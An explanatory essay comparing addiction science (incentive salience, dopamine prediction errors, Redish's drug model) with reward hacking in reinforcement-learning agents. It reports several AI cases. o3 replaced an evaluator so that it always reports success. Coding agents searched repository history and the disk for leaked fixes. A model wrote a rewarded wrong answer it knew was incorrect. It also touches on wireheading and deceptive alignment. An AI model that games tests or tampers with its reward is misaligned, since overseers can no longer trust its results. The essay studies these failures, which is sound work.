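# How learned wanting can override an agent's goals, in addiction and in reinforcement learning

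## What addiction and reward hacking have in common

Addiction is a chronic disorder in which a person feels compelled to seek and take a drug, loses control over how much they take, and often relapses after stopping. Reward hacking occurs when an artificial agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward strengthens or weakens the behaviour that came before it. Neuroscientists have modelled addiction as a breakdown of the same kind of learning in the brain, and some AI researchers have used addiction as an example of how a trained agent might go wrong.

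The philosopher Owen Flanagan (2013), in *The Shame of Addiction*, describes a person who resolves not to buy alcohol or cocaine and then finds herself driving to the liquor store or the crack house. Such lapses often follow a cue, meaning a sight, place or person that has come to predict the drug. *Investigating addiction responses and relapses*, in Psychiatric Times, describes a heroin patient who had withdrawal symptoms on returning home from inpatient treatment, probably as a conditioned response. Clinicians teach patients to avoid such triggers, but *It's MORe exciting than mu*, a paper on opioid receptors, reports that patients are often baffled by their failure to notice them. An abstinent user may drift towards someone who is using without recognising the signs. Relapse rates after treatment range from 40% to 60%, according to *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in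 Substance Use Disorders* (2025).

In the second case, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's model o3 a programming-contest problem. The model wrote a minimal program instead of a solution and replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success, so it received a perfect accuracy score of 1.0. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this and several similar runs.

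In both cases, learning has strengthened behaviour that works against a purpose. Much of the comparison depends on whose purpose it is. The drinker's behaviour works against her own purpose, while o3's worked against METR's, and it is an open question whether o3 shared that purpose.

### How a system learns what to pursue

Reinforcement learning treats an agent, whether an animal or a program, as moving through a series of situations, called states. In each state, the agent takes an action according to its policy, a rule that sets how likely each action is. Some states bring a reward, r. The reward need not be pleasant, and the agent need not represent it as a goal. The value of a state, V, is a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from it. For example, a lever that delivers food comes to have a high value even though the lever itself is not a reward.

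Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction on one method of learning values, temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent compares what it has just found with what it expected. In its simplest form the rule has two lines:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + ηδ

The first line gives the prediction error, δ, which is the reward received plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The second line moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence, and the learning rate η sets how far.

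Suppose a light comes on and then a lever appears. A rat presses the lever and receives food worth 1, and the trial ends. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 0.5, and let both values start at 0.

| Trial | δ when the lever appears | V(light) afterwards | δ when the food arrives | V(lever) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
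| After many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the food is a surprise, and only the lever gains value. On the second trial, the lever already has a value of 0.5, so its appearance produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the light begins to gain value too. After many trials, the food no longer produces an error, but the light does if it comes on without warning. Against a background with a value of 0, that error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the food doesn't arrive, the error is −1 and the lever's value drops to 0.5.

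Recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, show a similar pattern. Dopamine surges after an unexpected reward, and with learning the surge shifts to the cue that predicts the reward. This is why many researchers think that brief changes in dopamine signal the prediction error, δ. Redish stresses that δ is not pleasure, because once the animal predicts the food correctly, δ falls to zero and learning stops, however good the food tastes. Redish also likens value to "wanting", or incentive salience, which is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action.

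The parallel between addiction and current AI systems is weaker than the shared vocabulary makes it seem. Developers often train language models with methods that directly raise the probability of high-scoring outputs, and some of these methods learn no separate value estimates. A match between dopamine and δ therefore does not by itself show that a coding agent learns in the same way.

### Three failures

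An agent's designated objective is what its designers or users intend it to achieve, which is distinct from both reward and value. Designers can seldom measure that objective directly, so they reward a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests, which stand in for working code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how developers train coding agents this way. They find already-fixed bugs in public software projects, reset the code to its state before the fix, and give the agent the bug report. They then run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The reward depends on these tests, although the objective is a correct repair.

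Reward hacking exploits the gap between what an agent is rewarded for and what its designers want. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by giving agents visible tests of single features and holding back tests that combined those features. Every leading agent scored about as high as possible on the visible tests, but the shortfall on the held-out tests grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Smaller models had larger shortfalls, so some of the gap may reflect weak programming rather than reward hacking.

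Reward tampering, or wireheading, is a special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the reward signal or its inputs. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes tampering from other exploits using a small simulated agent that earns reward by relieving artificial needs, including a need to pick up objects. If the agent repeatedly drops and picks up the same key, it is exploiting the reward from within the simulated world. Using a special action to reset its needs to zero is tampering, because this changes the quantity from which the program computes the reward.

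An agent can also learn the wrong goal in training without hacking its reward. Suppose every training maze has a green lamp at its exit. An agent that heads for green lamps will score as well as one that heads for exits, and the designers will see the difference only when they move the lamp. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Rogero cites a similar case outside reinforcement learning, in which a model learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

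Real cases often mix these failures. o3 acted like a tampering agent when it replaced the evaluator, but METR points out that its evaluations give the model no reward. METR takes this as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training and kept doing so afterwards. Gui reached a similar view after testing coding models on 20 hard tasks in a sealed environment, with the network blocked and every trace of the later fix deleted. Nearly every model still searched the project's history, its raw storage or the whole disk for the answer. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked answers, but infers it from the models' behaviour, without records of their training.

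Addiction also has elements of both reward tampering and goal misgeneralization. Taking a drug resembles tampering because the drug acts directly on the brain's reward system. A person who relapses in response to a cue after months without the drug is acting on values learned earlier, which is closer to goal misgeneralization.

### Two meanings of "override"

In addiction, "override" means that a learned pull wins out over a goal the person endorses on reflection. Flanagan calls addicts "performatively inconsistent" because they resolve not to use and then use. They may or may not feel the pull as a desire. In *From Abstinence to Relapse*, an interview study at a compulsory rehabilitation centre in Changsha, China, 12 of 18 drug users reported urges while abstinent. Researchers have long debated whether relapse can also happen without any felt craving, though *Can the incentive-sensitization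 theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) cites several studies in which stronger craving was associated with relapse.

A rat can work hard for a drug, but as Flanagan notes, it cannot consciously resolve to abstain because its life is going badly. Animal experiments can therefore help explain the drug's pull, but evidence about the goal it overrides has to come from people. Even people do not always have this conflict, because some users have not resolved to abstain when they take the drug. Flanagan discusses such willing addicts, including the unashamed regulars of the Bombay opium dens in a memoir by Thayil. He argues that a willing user who could stop by deciding to is not an addict, and that one who could not has lost control without knowing it.

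An artificial agent's designated objective exists first in its designers' minds. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. If gaming the tests earned reward, the agent may learn a disposition to game tests and have no competing goal. That disposition then overrides the designers' purpose, but not any goal of the agent's own. An early agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. METR observes that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was failing to do what its designers intended.

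Language models are a harder case, because they can describe the objective. After o3 produced one of its plans to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The answers show that o3 could represent the user's intention, at least when questioned. But o3 may have known what the user wanted without adopting it as a goal, so the answers don't show that it acted against a goal of its own.

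To show a real conflict between learned wanting and an agent's objective, researchers would also need evidence that the agent reliably pursues the objective when the reward channel (the route by which it receives or sees its reward, such as a displayed score) and its cues are absent. The agent should still be working out the better action during the lapse. Researchers should also be able to trace the lapse to the learned association and restore the better action by removing that association.

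The closest candidate for a parallel with addiction comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). During training, the model worked on a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24, but a faulty label gave a higher reward for 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48. It even wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", before giving 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in the previous model. Anthropic used a method that maps which internal features contribute to an output, and traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which puts internal states into words, described the problem as a familiar one whose standard answer is 48.

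This case is closer to an internal override than o3's answers are, because the correct calculation and the rewarded response appear in the same stretch of reasoning. The problem statement acts much like a cue. But the conflict is between a calculated answer and a memorised one, which is more like slipping into a habit than breaking a resolution. The distress in the text is even weaker evidence of an override, because a feature for panic and anxiety was active in these episodes but also in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress.

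### Where the comparison came from

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain could act as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the discovery began when James Olds was using a hand-held button to give quarter-second bursts of current to a rat in an open enclosure, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last burst. In later tests in a chamber with a lever, some rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a Macmillan textbook. Olds titled a 1956 article "Pleasure centers in the brain". The lever presses are evidence of reinforcement, but pleasure was a further inference, which later work on "wanting" put in doubt.

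The word "wireheading" evokes this wire in the head. AI researchers use it for agents that are "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward", a phrase Metoyer quotes from Everitt and Hutter. The parallel with the rats is imperfect because the experimenters supplied both the wire and the lever, while o3 found a way to the evaluator on its own.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compared people with addictions to misaligned AI agents in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Nadia Mir-Montazeri had treated people with addictions as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. The post opens with "Dave", a composite of several patients, who starts using drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 and becomes homeless after fights with his family about his drug use. He keeps coming back in tears to ask for a few nights on the couch, and each time he disappears with whatever money and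 valuables he can carry.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that Dave resembles an agent that maximises a single quantity. They draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek many of the same means. They find three of five such means in addiction: acquiring resources, perfecting techniques, and protecting one's goals from change. Their example of the last is drug culture, which makes it harder to stop, though they concede that individual users probably do not intend this effect. The addict also deceives people, because he needs shelter, money or prescriptions from them and they would refuse if they knew his purpose.

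Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner propose the analogy as a tool but acknowledge its limits. Addiction tends to erode a person's cognitive abilities, which restricts the harm that person can do, while AI systems have no such restriction by default. Readers can also easily picture addicts' motives because addicts are human, and that familiarity could mislead them about a machine. Finally, the two researchers could not find a clean match in addiction for deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI system might feign good behaviour until the threat of modification has passed.

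The post cites research on dopamine and the prefrontal cortex, but its argument rests on what addicts do. Theft and lying can come from many mechanisms, and the post notes that deception is common among people and animals without addictions. It also equates the addict's utility with drug consumption. This leaves out the conflict Flanagan describes, because an agent that only maximises heroin has no resolution to break. However, when Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner discuss treatment, they write that hardly anyone stays sober without wanting to, which presupposes that the same person has a second goal.

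## How a learned cue comes to be wanted more than liked

Pleasure and withdrawal don't fully explain why people who have resolved to stay sober sometimes take drugs anyway. Some people with addictions keep taking drugs that they say they no longer enjoy, and many relapse months or years after their withdrawal symptoms have gone. Cocaine causes only weak withdrawal and nicotine gives no great pleasure, yet people become addicted to both.

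In *The neural basis of drug craving*, Robinson and Berridge (1993) proposed the incentive-sensitization theory. According to this theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system overreact to drugs and their cues. The cues then exert a stronger pull, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. Robinson and Berridge called this pull incentive salience, or "wanting", and distinguished it from "liking", the pleasure of receiving the reward.

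Wanting usually means a conscious desire for something a person expects to be good, while "wanting" in quotation marks refers to incentive salience. According to Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, incentive salience normally adds urgency to a conscious desire. In addiction, however, a person can "want" a drug without consciously desiring it.

### From cue to craving

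Someone who often takes cocaine in the same bathroom learns that the bathroom predicts cocaine, much as a rat learns that a light predicts food. Seeing the bathroom then triggers dopamine release in the mesolimbic system, a pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and related areas. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, this release gives the cue its incentive salience.

So far, a drug cue works like the smell of a bakery. The difference comes from sensitization, a lasting increase in the response to a drug after repeated exposure. The opposite effect, tolerance, is better known, but Robinson and Berridge (2024) report in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that amphetamine, cocaine, opioids and alcohol can all produce sensitization too. In a sensitized animal, the same dose releases more dopamine, and this change can last for months or years after the last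 dose.

The timing of doses affects how strongly sensitization develops. Rats that take cocaine in bursts separated by pauses become more sensitized, and behave more as if addicted, than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day. Bursts are also closer to how most people use the drug. After very heavy use, tolerance can hide sensitization for days or weeks, but sensitization reappears as tolerance fades. This may help explain why craving can be stronger after a month of abstinence than in the first few days.

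The heightened dopamine response occurs together with drug cues, so learning directs most of the extra "wanting" at those cues and little at other rewards. According to the theory, the brain systems that produce pleasure do not sensitize, so the gap between "wanting" and liking widens with drug use.

A sensitized system overreacts briefly when a cue appears, especially in places where the person has used the drug, rather than staying overactive all the time. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke, who typically start to crave a cigarette only near the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to light one. Stress or excitement can strengthen the reaction, and vividly imagining the drug can trigger it even without a cue.

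### Rats that liked sugar but did not seek it

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, a sensitized user should enjoy each dose more and get by on less, which doesn't resemble addiction. Berridge and his colleagues tested this idea by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without making the animal work for anything.

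The researchers used a toxin to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum of rats. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they showed normal signs of liking a sweet solution when it was put into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals made them like a different sweet taste more. The rats could apparently still feel pleasure but had lost the motivation to seek it.

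This experiment shows only that liking a taste does not require dopamine. A theory of addiction also needs evidence that extra dopamine increases "wanting" alone. Robinson and Berridge report that stimulating the mesolimbic system made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their facial signs of liking. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine lowered ratings of wanting a reward but not of liking it. Some of these studies used addictive drugs as the reward, which matters because a rat's reaction to sugar is weak evidence about a drug user's euphoria.

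### Cues that act like magnets

Suppose a rat sees a lever slide out of a wall just before food drops into a nearby dish, and the food arrives whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the dish when the lever appears, which researchers call goal-tracking. Others approach the lever and may even nibble it, which is called sign-tracking. Both kinds of rat have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers treat the lever itself as attractive.

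Sign-tracking depends on dopamine, and rats prone to it also have weaker control over their attention. A similar attraction to cues in people may explain why some drug users "chase ghosts", searching for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. Cues also capture attention. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which heroin users whose attention was drawn more strongly to heroin cues were more likely to relapse within three months.

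A cue that predicts food half the time produces stronger sign-tracking in rats than a cue that always predicts it. This is odd if a cue's pull depends only on its learned value, because temporal-difference learning gives the certain cue a value of about 1 and the uncertain cue about 0.5 when the food is worth 1. Robinson and Berridge report that uncertainty increases the mesolimbic response to the cue. Rats exposed to uncertain rewards also respond more strongly to amphetamine later, as if they had already taken drugs.

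Prediction errors may explain this. Once a rat has learned the certain cue, δ is 0 when the food arrives. With the uncertain cue, δ is about +0.5 when food arrives and −0.5 when it doesn't, however long the training lasts. The food therefore keeps producing bursts of dopamine at irregular intervals, which might sensitize the system much as intermittent drug doses do. This would be most relevant to gambling, which pays out unpredictably and involves no drug.

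### How bodily state changes a cue's pull

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, built a model in which a cue's pull depends on its learned value, V, and on a factor κ (kappa) that reflects the current state of the body and brain. Hunger, intoxication and sensitization can all raise κ, while a full stomach lowers it for food. If the state has not changed since the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. The model has two forms:

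pull = V × κ

pull = V + log κ

The multiplying form applies when a cue becomes more or less attractive, as a food cue does when hunger changes. The adding form applies when a cue changes from repellent to attractive or the reverse. This form adds the natural logarithm of κ, which is 0 when κ is 1. A κ of 1 therefore leaves the learned value unchanged in both forms, since multiplying by 1 also has no effect.

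In the researchers' simulation, a cue's value rises towards 1.3 and reaches about 1.25 after ten steps. The value of a cue for something unpleasant falls to about −1.25 in the same way. The table shows how a sudden change in κ would affect each cue.

| κ | Pull of the pleasant cue (1.25 × κ) | Pull of the unpleasant cue (−1.25 + log κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −2.86 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | −0.15 |
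| 10 | 12.5 | 1.05 |

When κ is 3, the pleasant cue attracts the animal three times as strongly, although the animal has learned nothing new. When κ is 10, log κ is about 2.30. Adding this raises the unpleasant cue's value from −1.25 to about +1.05, so the animal should now approach a cue it used to avoid.

Multiplying by a negative number would also turn a repellent cue into an attractive one, but it would reverse the order of the animal's preferences. Suppose three salt solutions have values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5. Multiplying by −1 would make the worst solution the best. Adding 2.30 gives 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8, which keeps them in order. Zhang and colleagues argue that when real cues change from repellent to attractive, the best option usually remains the best.

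Unlike temporal-difference learning, the κ model changes a cue's pull as soon as the animal's bodily state changes. With temporal-difference learning alone, the animal would have to experience the reward again in its new state before the cue could gain value.

Berridge's laboratory tested this difference with salt. Rats learned that one tone predicted an unpleasant solution three times as salty as seawater, another predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, an area that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. At first, only the sugar tone produced strong firing. The researchers then used injections to deplete the rats of sodium overnight, a state the animals had never experienced, and played the tones again without salt or sugar. The salt tone now produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, while the response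 to the other two tones did not increase. In related experiments, rats that had tasted a sour or bitter liquid only with salt drank the liquid when depleted of sodium, before they had tasted salt again.

The rats had no chance to learn that salt had become valuable, so no prediction error could have revised the value of the tone paired with it. The experiment therefore separates "wanting" from learned value, but not from liking, because sodium depletion also makes salt taste good.

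An experiment with amphetamine comes closer to separating "wanting" from liking. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Normally their neurons fired most to the first cue, the earliest sign that sugar was coming. After repeated doses of amphetamine had sensitized the rats, or after a single dose just before the test, firing shifted towards the second cue. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cue in the new state, and their response to the sugar itself did not change. In the full model, κ multiplies only the immediate reward, so it strengthens the cue next to the sugar but not the earlier one. This interpretation assumes that the rats "wanted" the second cue more, and Zhang and colleagues support it with videos in which the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish more often during that cue.

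A system that plans ahead might also explain the salt result, because it could work out that salt would now be useful. Zhang and colleagues reply that a planner has no obvious reason to drop its goal when a cue disappears. Amphetamine made rats press harder for sugar while a sugar cue was on, for about 30 seconds at a time. The effect stopped between cues, even though the drug was still in their brains.

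The model gives no rule for calculating κ from a bodily state, so it is easier to fit the model to a known result than to predict how large an effect will be. The model does show how someone could know that a drug is not worth taking and still strongly want it, because in this account sensitization raises κ for drug cues without changing V. In Redish's model, by contrast, the drug corrupts the prediction error and so inflates V itself.

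### Attraction to a painful object

In most of these experiments, the animals also liked the reward. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tested whether rats could "want" something that only hurt them. They made neurons light-sensitive in the central amygdala, a region that helps give events motivational importance. A laser then activated these neurons whenever a rat came within 2 cm of a metal rod that delivered shocks. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, often kicking bedding over it. The other rats kept going back, receiving an average of five shocks on the first day and eight on the third.

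Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment in *Wanting what hurts* and found a larger effect. Their rats received about 14 shocks a session, compared with 1.75 for controls. The rats also climbed over a barrier and touched the rod about 10 to 12 times in 20 minutes. The barrier was new to them, so habit is an unlikely explanation. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. When the researchers turned the laser off for a day, the number of shocks fell to two or three, and when they turned it back on, the number rose to about 11. As in the κ model, most of the attraction depended on the brain's current state.

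The rats might have put up with the shocks to get the laser stimulation. Nguyen and Berridge tested this by letting the rats earn the laser without shocks. Some never worked for it, yet they still returned to the shock rod. The rats could also have triggered the laser safely by staying close to the rod without touching it, but none did. A harmless rod that triggered the laser attracted them no more than it attracted controls. These results do not fully rule out the explanation, because rats that worked for the laser also tended to take more shocks. That difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 11 rats that had not worked for the laser.

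The shocks probably still hurt, since the rats flinched and began avoiding the rod almost as soon as the laser was off. Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the rats "wanted" the rod, not the shocks. The same kind of stimulation can also make rats prefer one ordinary reward over another. When Warlow and colleagues paired the laser with either sugar or cocaine, rats chose the paired reward 87% of the time, while controls chose the two about equally often.

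*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), a review, argues that wanting normally works by influencing the value of a reward, and that cases where wanting changes without liking often involve artificial interference with dopamine. Toxins and lasers do interfere with dopamine artificially, but so do addictive drugs, so this objection weakens the theory more as an account of everyday motivation than as an account of addiction.

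### Evidence from people

Cocaine users sometimes choose the drug without knowing it. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to cause pleasure or any detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both were placebo and often insisted they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a small dose of morphine that they called placebo, though they would not work for a real placebo.

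Berridge also describes an effect of this kind in people without addictions. Thirsty volunteers were shown happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and less after angry faces, but their reported mood did not change. These experiments show that people can respond to an incentive without knowing why. They don't test whether repeated drug use sensitizes the response.

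Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Many patients take dopamine agonists, medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on these medicines may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. That figure includes urges that never become addictions. The urges appear after treatment begins, and this timing is better evidence that dopamine causes them than a brain scan of someone who already has an addiction.

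Some Parkinson's patients also take far more L-Dopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, than their doctors prescribe, and may visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. They do not necessarily like the drug more than other patients do. In one study, L-Dopa released more dopamine in patients with compulsive behaviour than in other patients while they looked at pictures related to their addiction.

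King and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, followed 190 young drinkers in Chicago for ten years. At the start, and again after five and ten years, they drank a fixed dose of alcohol in one session and a placebo in another, without knowing which was which. They rated how much they liked the effect and whether they would like more of the drink. After ten years, 39 had alcohol use disorder. In this group, wanting rose over the decade compared with the other participants, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Liking was higher from the start and stayed high, but its further rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

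King and colleagues describe this as the first support for the theory from a study that tested the same people repeatedly. As a test of the theory, it is limited because participants reported a conscious desire for more alcohol, while incentive salience can act without awareness. The study could also easily have missed a real increase in liking, because it had only 39 participants, about half of them with a mild disorder. It is therefore stronger evidence that liking does not fall than that it does not rise.

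### Whether liking must fall

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge wrote that addicts often like drugs less as they come to want them more, and their diagram showed pleasure declining. Some critics took this decline to be part of the theory and pointed out that there was little evidence for it. In their 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding. They say the theory only requires "wanting" to grow out of proportion to liking, so liking itself could stay the same.

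Studies of alcohol suggest that liking often stays high. An editorial on King's results, *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021), stressed that alcohol's rewarding effects did not wane as the disorder developed. *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life* (Fridberg, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies in which people answered questions on their phones while drinking. Riskier drinkers reported more liking as well as more wanting than light drinkers, even after the researchers accounted for level of intoxication.

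Pleasure may also affect who is at risk. In King's study, the people who liked alcohol most at the first test were among the most likely to develop a disorder. They may have drunk more because they enjoyed it, and so become more sensitized. People who crave a drug that gives them no pleasure are an extreme case, at least among drinkers.

### Withdrawal theories

Opponent-process theory explains addiction as an escape from distress. Each dose of a drug sets off a pleasant response (the a-process), and the brain counters it with an unpleasant one (the b-process) to restore balance. With repeated use, the b-process grows stronger and lasts longer while the a-process stays the same. The drug then gives less pleasure, its absence causes more distress, and the person takes it mainly for relief. Koob and colleagues later attributed much of the b-process to corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a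 brain chemical involved in stress.

Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but they doubt that this is the main cause of addiction, because relieving the distress would then end the addiction. They cite a study in which cocaine users had fairly mild, short-lived withdrawal and no lasting mood problems over 28 days. They also report that rats will seek out stimulation that increases CRF signals, which would be strange if CRF simply caused distress. However, when Nguyen and Berridge offered nine rats laser stimulation of CRF neurons in the central amygdala, the rats neither worked for it nor avoided it.

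*Influence of real-world cue exposure and mood states on drinking* (Meredith, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) found some support for both theories. Every morning for two weeks, fifty adults with alcohol use disorder reported the previous day's mood, craving, drinking and alcohol cues, such as bars or advertisements. They drank more on days when they saw more kinds of cue, but did not report more craving. Worse moods went with more craving but not more drinking. Bad moods also strengthened the link between cues and drinking, especially in people who said they drank to avoid feeling bad when they stopped.

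Drinking more after seeing cues, without feeling more craving, fits the idea that "wanting" can act unconsciously. A bad mood could also raise κ. But people who already plan to drink are more likely to go to a bar, so the plan could explain both why they saw the cues and why they drank more.

*Drinking motives among patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026), a two-year study, found that patients' most common main motive was enhancement, meaning drinking to feel good, rather than coping with distress. Few of these patients had serious anxiety or depression, so relief may matter more in other groups. The result is evidence that not everyone drinks mainly to relieve distress, but drinking to feel good suggests liking at least as much as "wanting".

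### Too much dopamine or too little

Some researchers attribute addiction to a shortage of dopamine activity. Brain scans often show fewer D2 dopamine receptors in people with addictions, and these researchers argue that the loss dulls the brain's response to all rewards. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause the loss, because neurons can reduce their receptors in response to repeated surges of dopamine. Some studies also find no loss, and people who do have fewer receptors often still have strong brain reactions to drug cues.

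The setting of the scan may explain part of the disagreement. Cocaine users showed sensitized dopamine responses when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. A laboratory, like the aeroplane for the flight attendants, may be a place where the person has learned not to expect the drug. Dopamine activity could then be low in general and still surge in response to cues. But supporters of the theory can also easily attribute negative results to the setting, unless a study compares the same people in both settings.

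### Why most users do not become addicted

Most people who try a drug never become addicted. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

Robinson and Berridge therefore apply their theory only to people who are vulnerable to sensitization. Genes, sex, hormones, past stress and the setting in which someone takes the drug all affect this vulnerability. Other users may take drugs for pleasure, company or relief and still be able to stop. This restriction fits the evidence but makes the theory harder to test in people. Unless researchers can measure sensitization independently, they can explain anyone who quits easily by saying the person was never sensitized.

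## How a drug corrupts the brain's learning signal

In temporal-difference learning, δ normally falls to 0 once the learned value matches the reward, so learning stops. In 2004, Redish proposed a model in which addictive drugs keep δ from falling to 0. Cocaine raises dopamine by acting directly on the brain's chemistry, so even a user who fully expects the drug gets a surge. If dopamine carries δ, every dose counts as better than expected, no matter how many came before it.

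### Blocking

Some of the best evidence that surprise drives learning comes from a procedure called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar water. The experimenter then turns on a light along with the tone before giving the same sugar water. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the sugar water and δ is 0. A rat without the earlier training on the tone learns about the light normally.

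Waelti (2001) recorded from dopamine neurons in primates during this procedure and found that their firing followed the prediction error, but recordings alone cannot show that the firing causes the learning. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues that tested this directly. They made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, then used a laser to make the neurons fire just as the rats received sugar they already expected. These rats did learn about the second cue. When it later appeared alone, without sugar or the laser, they went to the place where the sugar used to arrive. Rats that received the same stimulation between trials showed the usual blocking. In a follow-up experiment, stimulating the neurons when expected sugar failed to arrive slowed the rats' unlearning.

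The laser added a burst of dopamine that the rats' predictions could not cancel, which is what Redish supposes a drug does.

### A surge that prediction cannot cancel

Redish kept the rule for updating values and changed the rule for the error:

δ = max{γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

Here R is the ordinary reward, and d is the time the agent spent in the old state, so γ^d discounts what follows by that delay. D is the dopamine surge that the drug produces by itself. Food produces no such surge, and Redish uses the ordinary rule for it, under which δ can be negative.

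The new rule sets δ to either the ordinary error plus D or D alone, whichever is larger. While the drug is still better than expected, the ordinary error is positive and D adds to it. Once the learned value exceeds the real reward, the ordinary error becomes negative. This would normally lower the value, but δ cannot fall below D, so the value keeps rising.

This floor matters more than the addition. If D were merely added to the ordinary error, the value would stop rising at R + D, where the prediction would cancel both the reward and the drug's surge.

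In Redish's simulations of drug choice, R was 1 and D was 0.025. If the learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, and each trial ends with the reward, then δ on the first receipt is 1 − 0 + 0.025 = 1.025, and the value rises from 0 to 0.1025. The value passes 1 on the 36th receipt. From then on, δ is always 0.025, and each receipt adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value. Another 400 receipts therefore add 1.0, as much as the real reward.

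| Receipts | Value of the state before food | Value of the state before the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 436 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

In the model, the drug is hard to tell from food the first few dozen times the agent receives it. Redish uses this to explain why people start taking a drug because it is rewarding and only gradually come to take it compulsively. The model produces this change without sensitization or tolerance.

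### What the simulated users did

Redish had an agent choose repeatedly between a path to the drug and a path to an ordinary reward, with probabilities proportional to their values. The agent took the drug more often late in the simulation than early on, but a larger alternative reward made it take the drug less often at both stages. By the figures in the table above, after 436 receipts, an agent that chose this way between the drug, worth 2, and food, worth 1, would take the drug two times in three. If the food were worth 3, it would take the drug two times in five.

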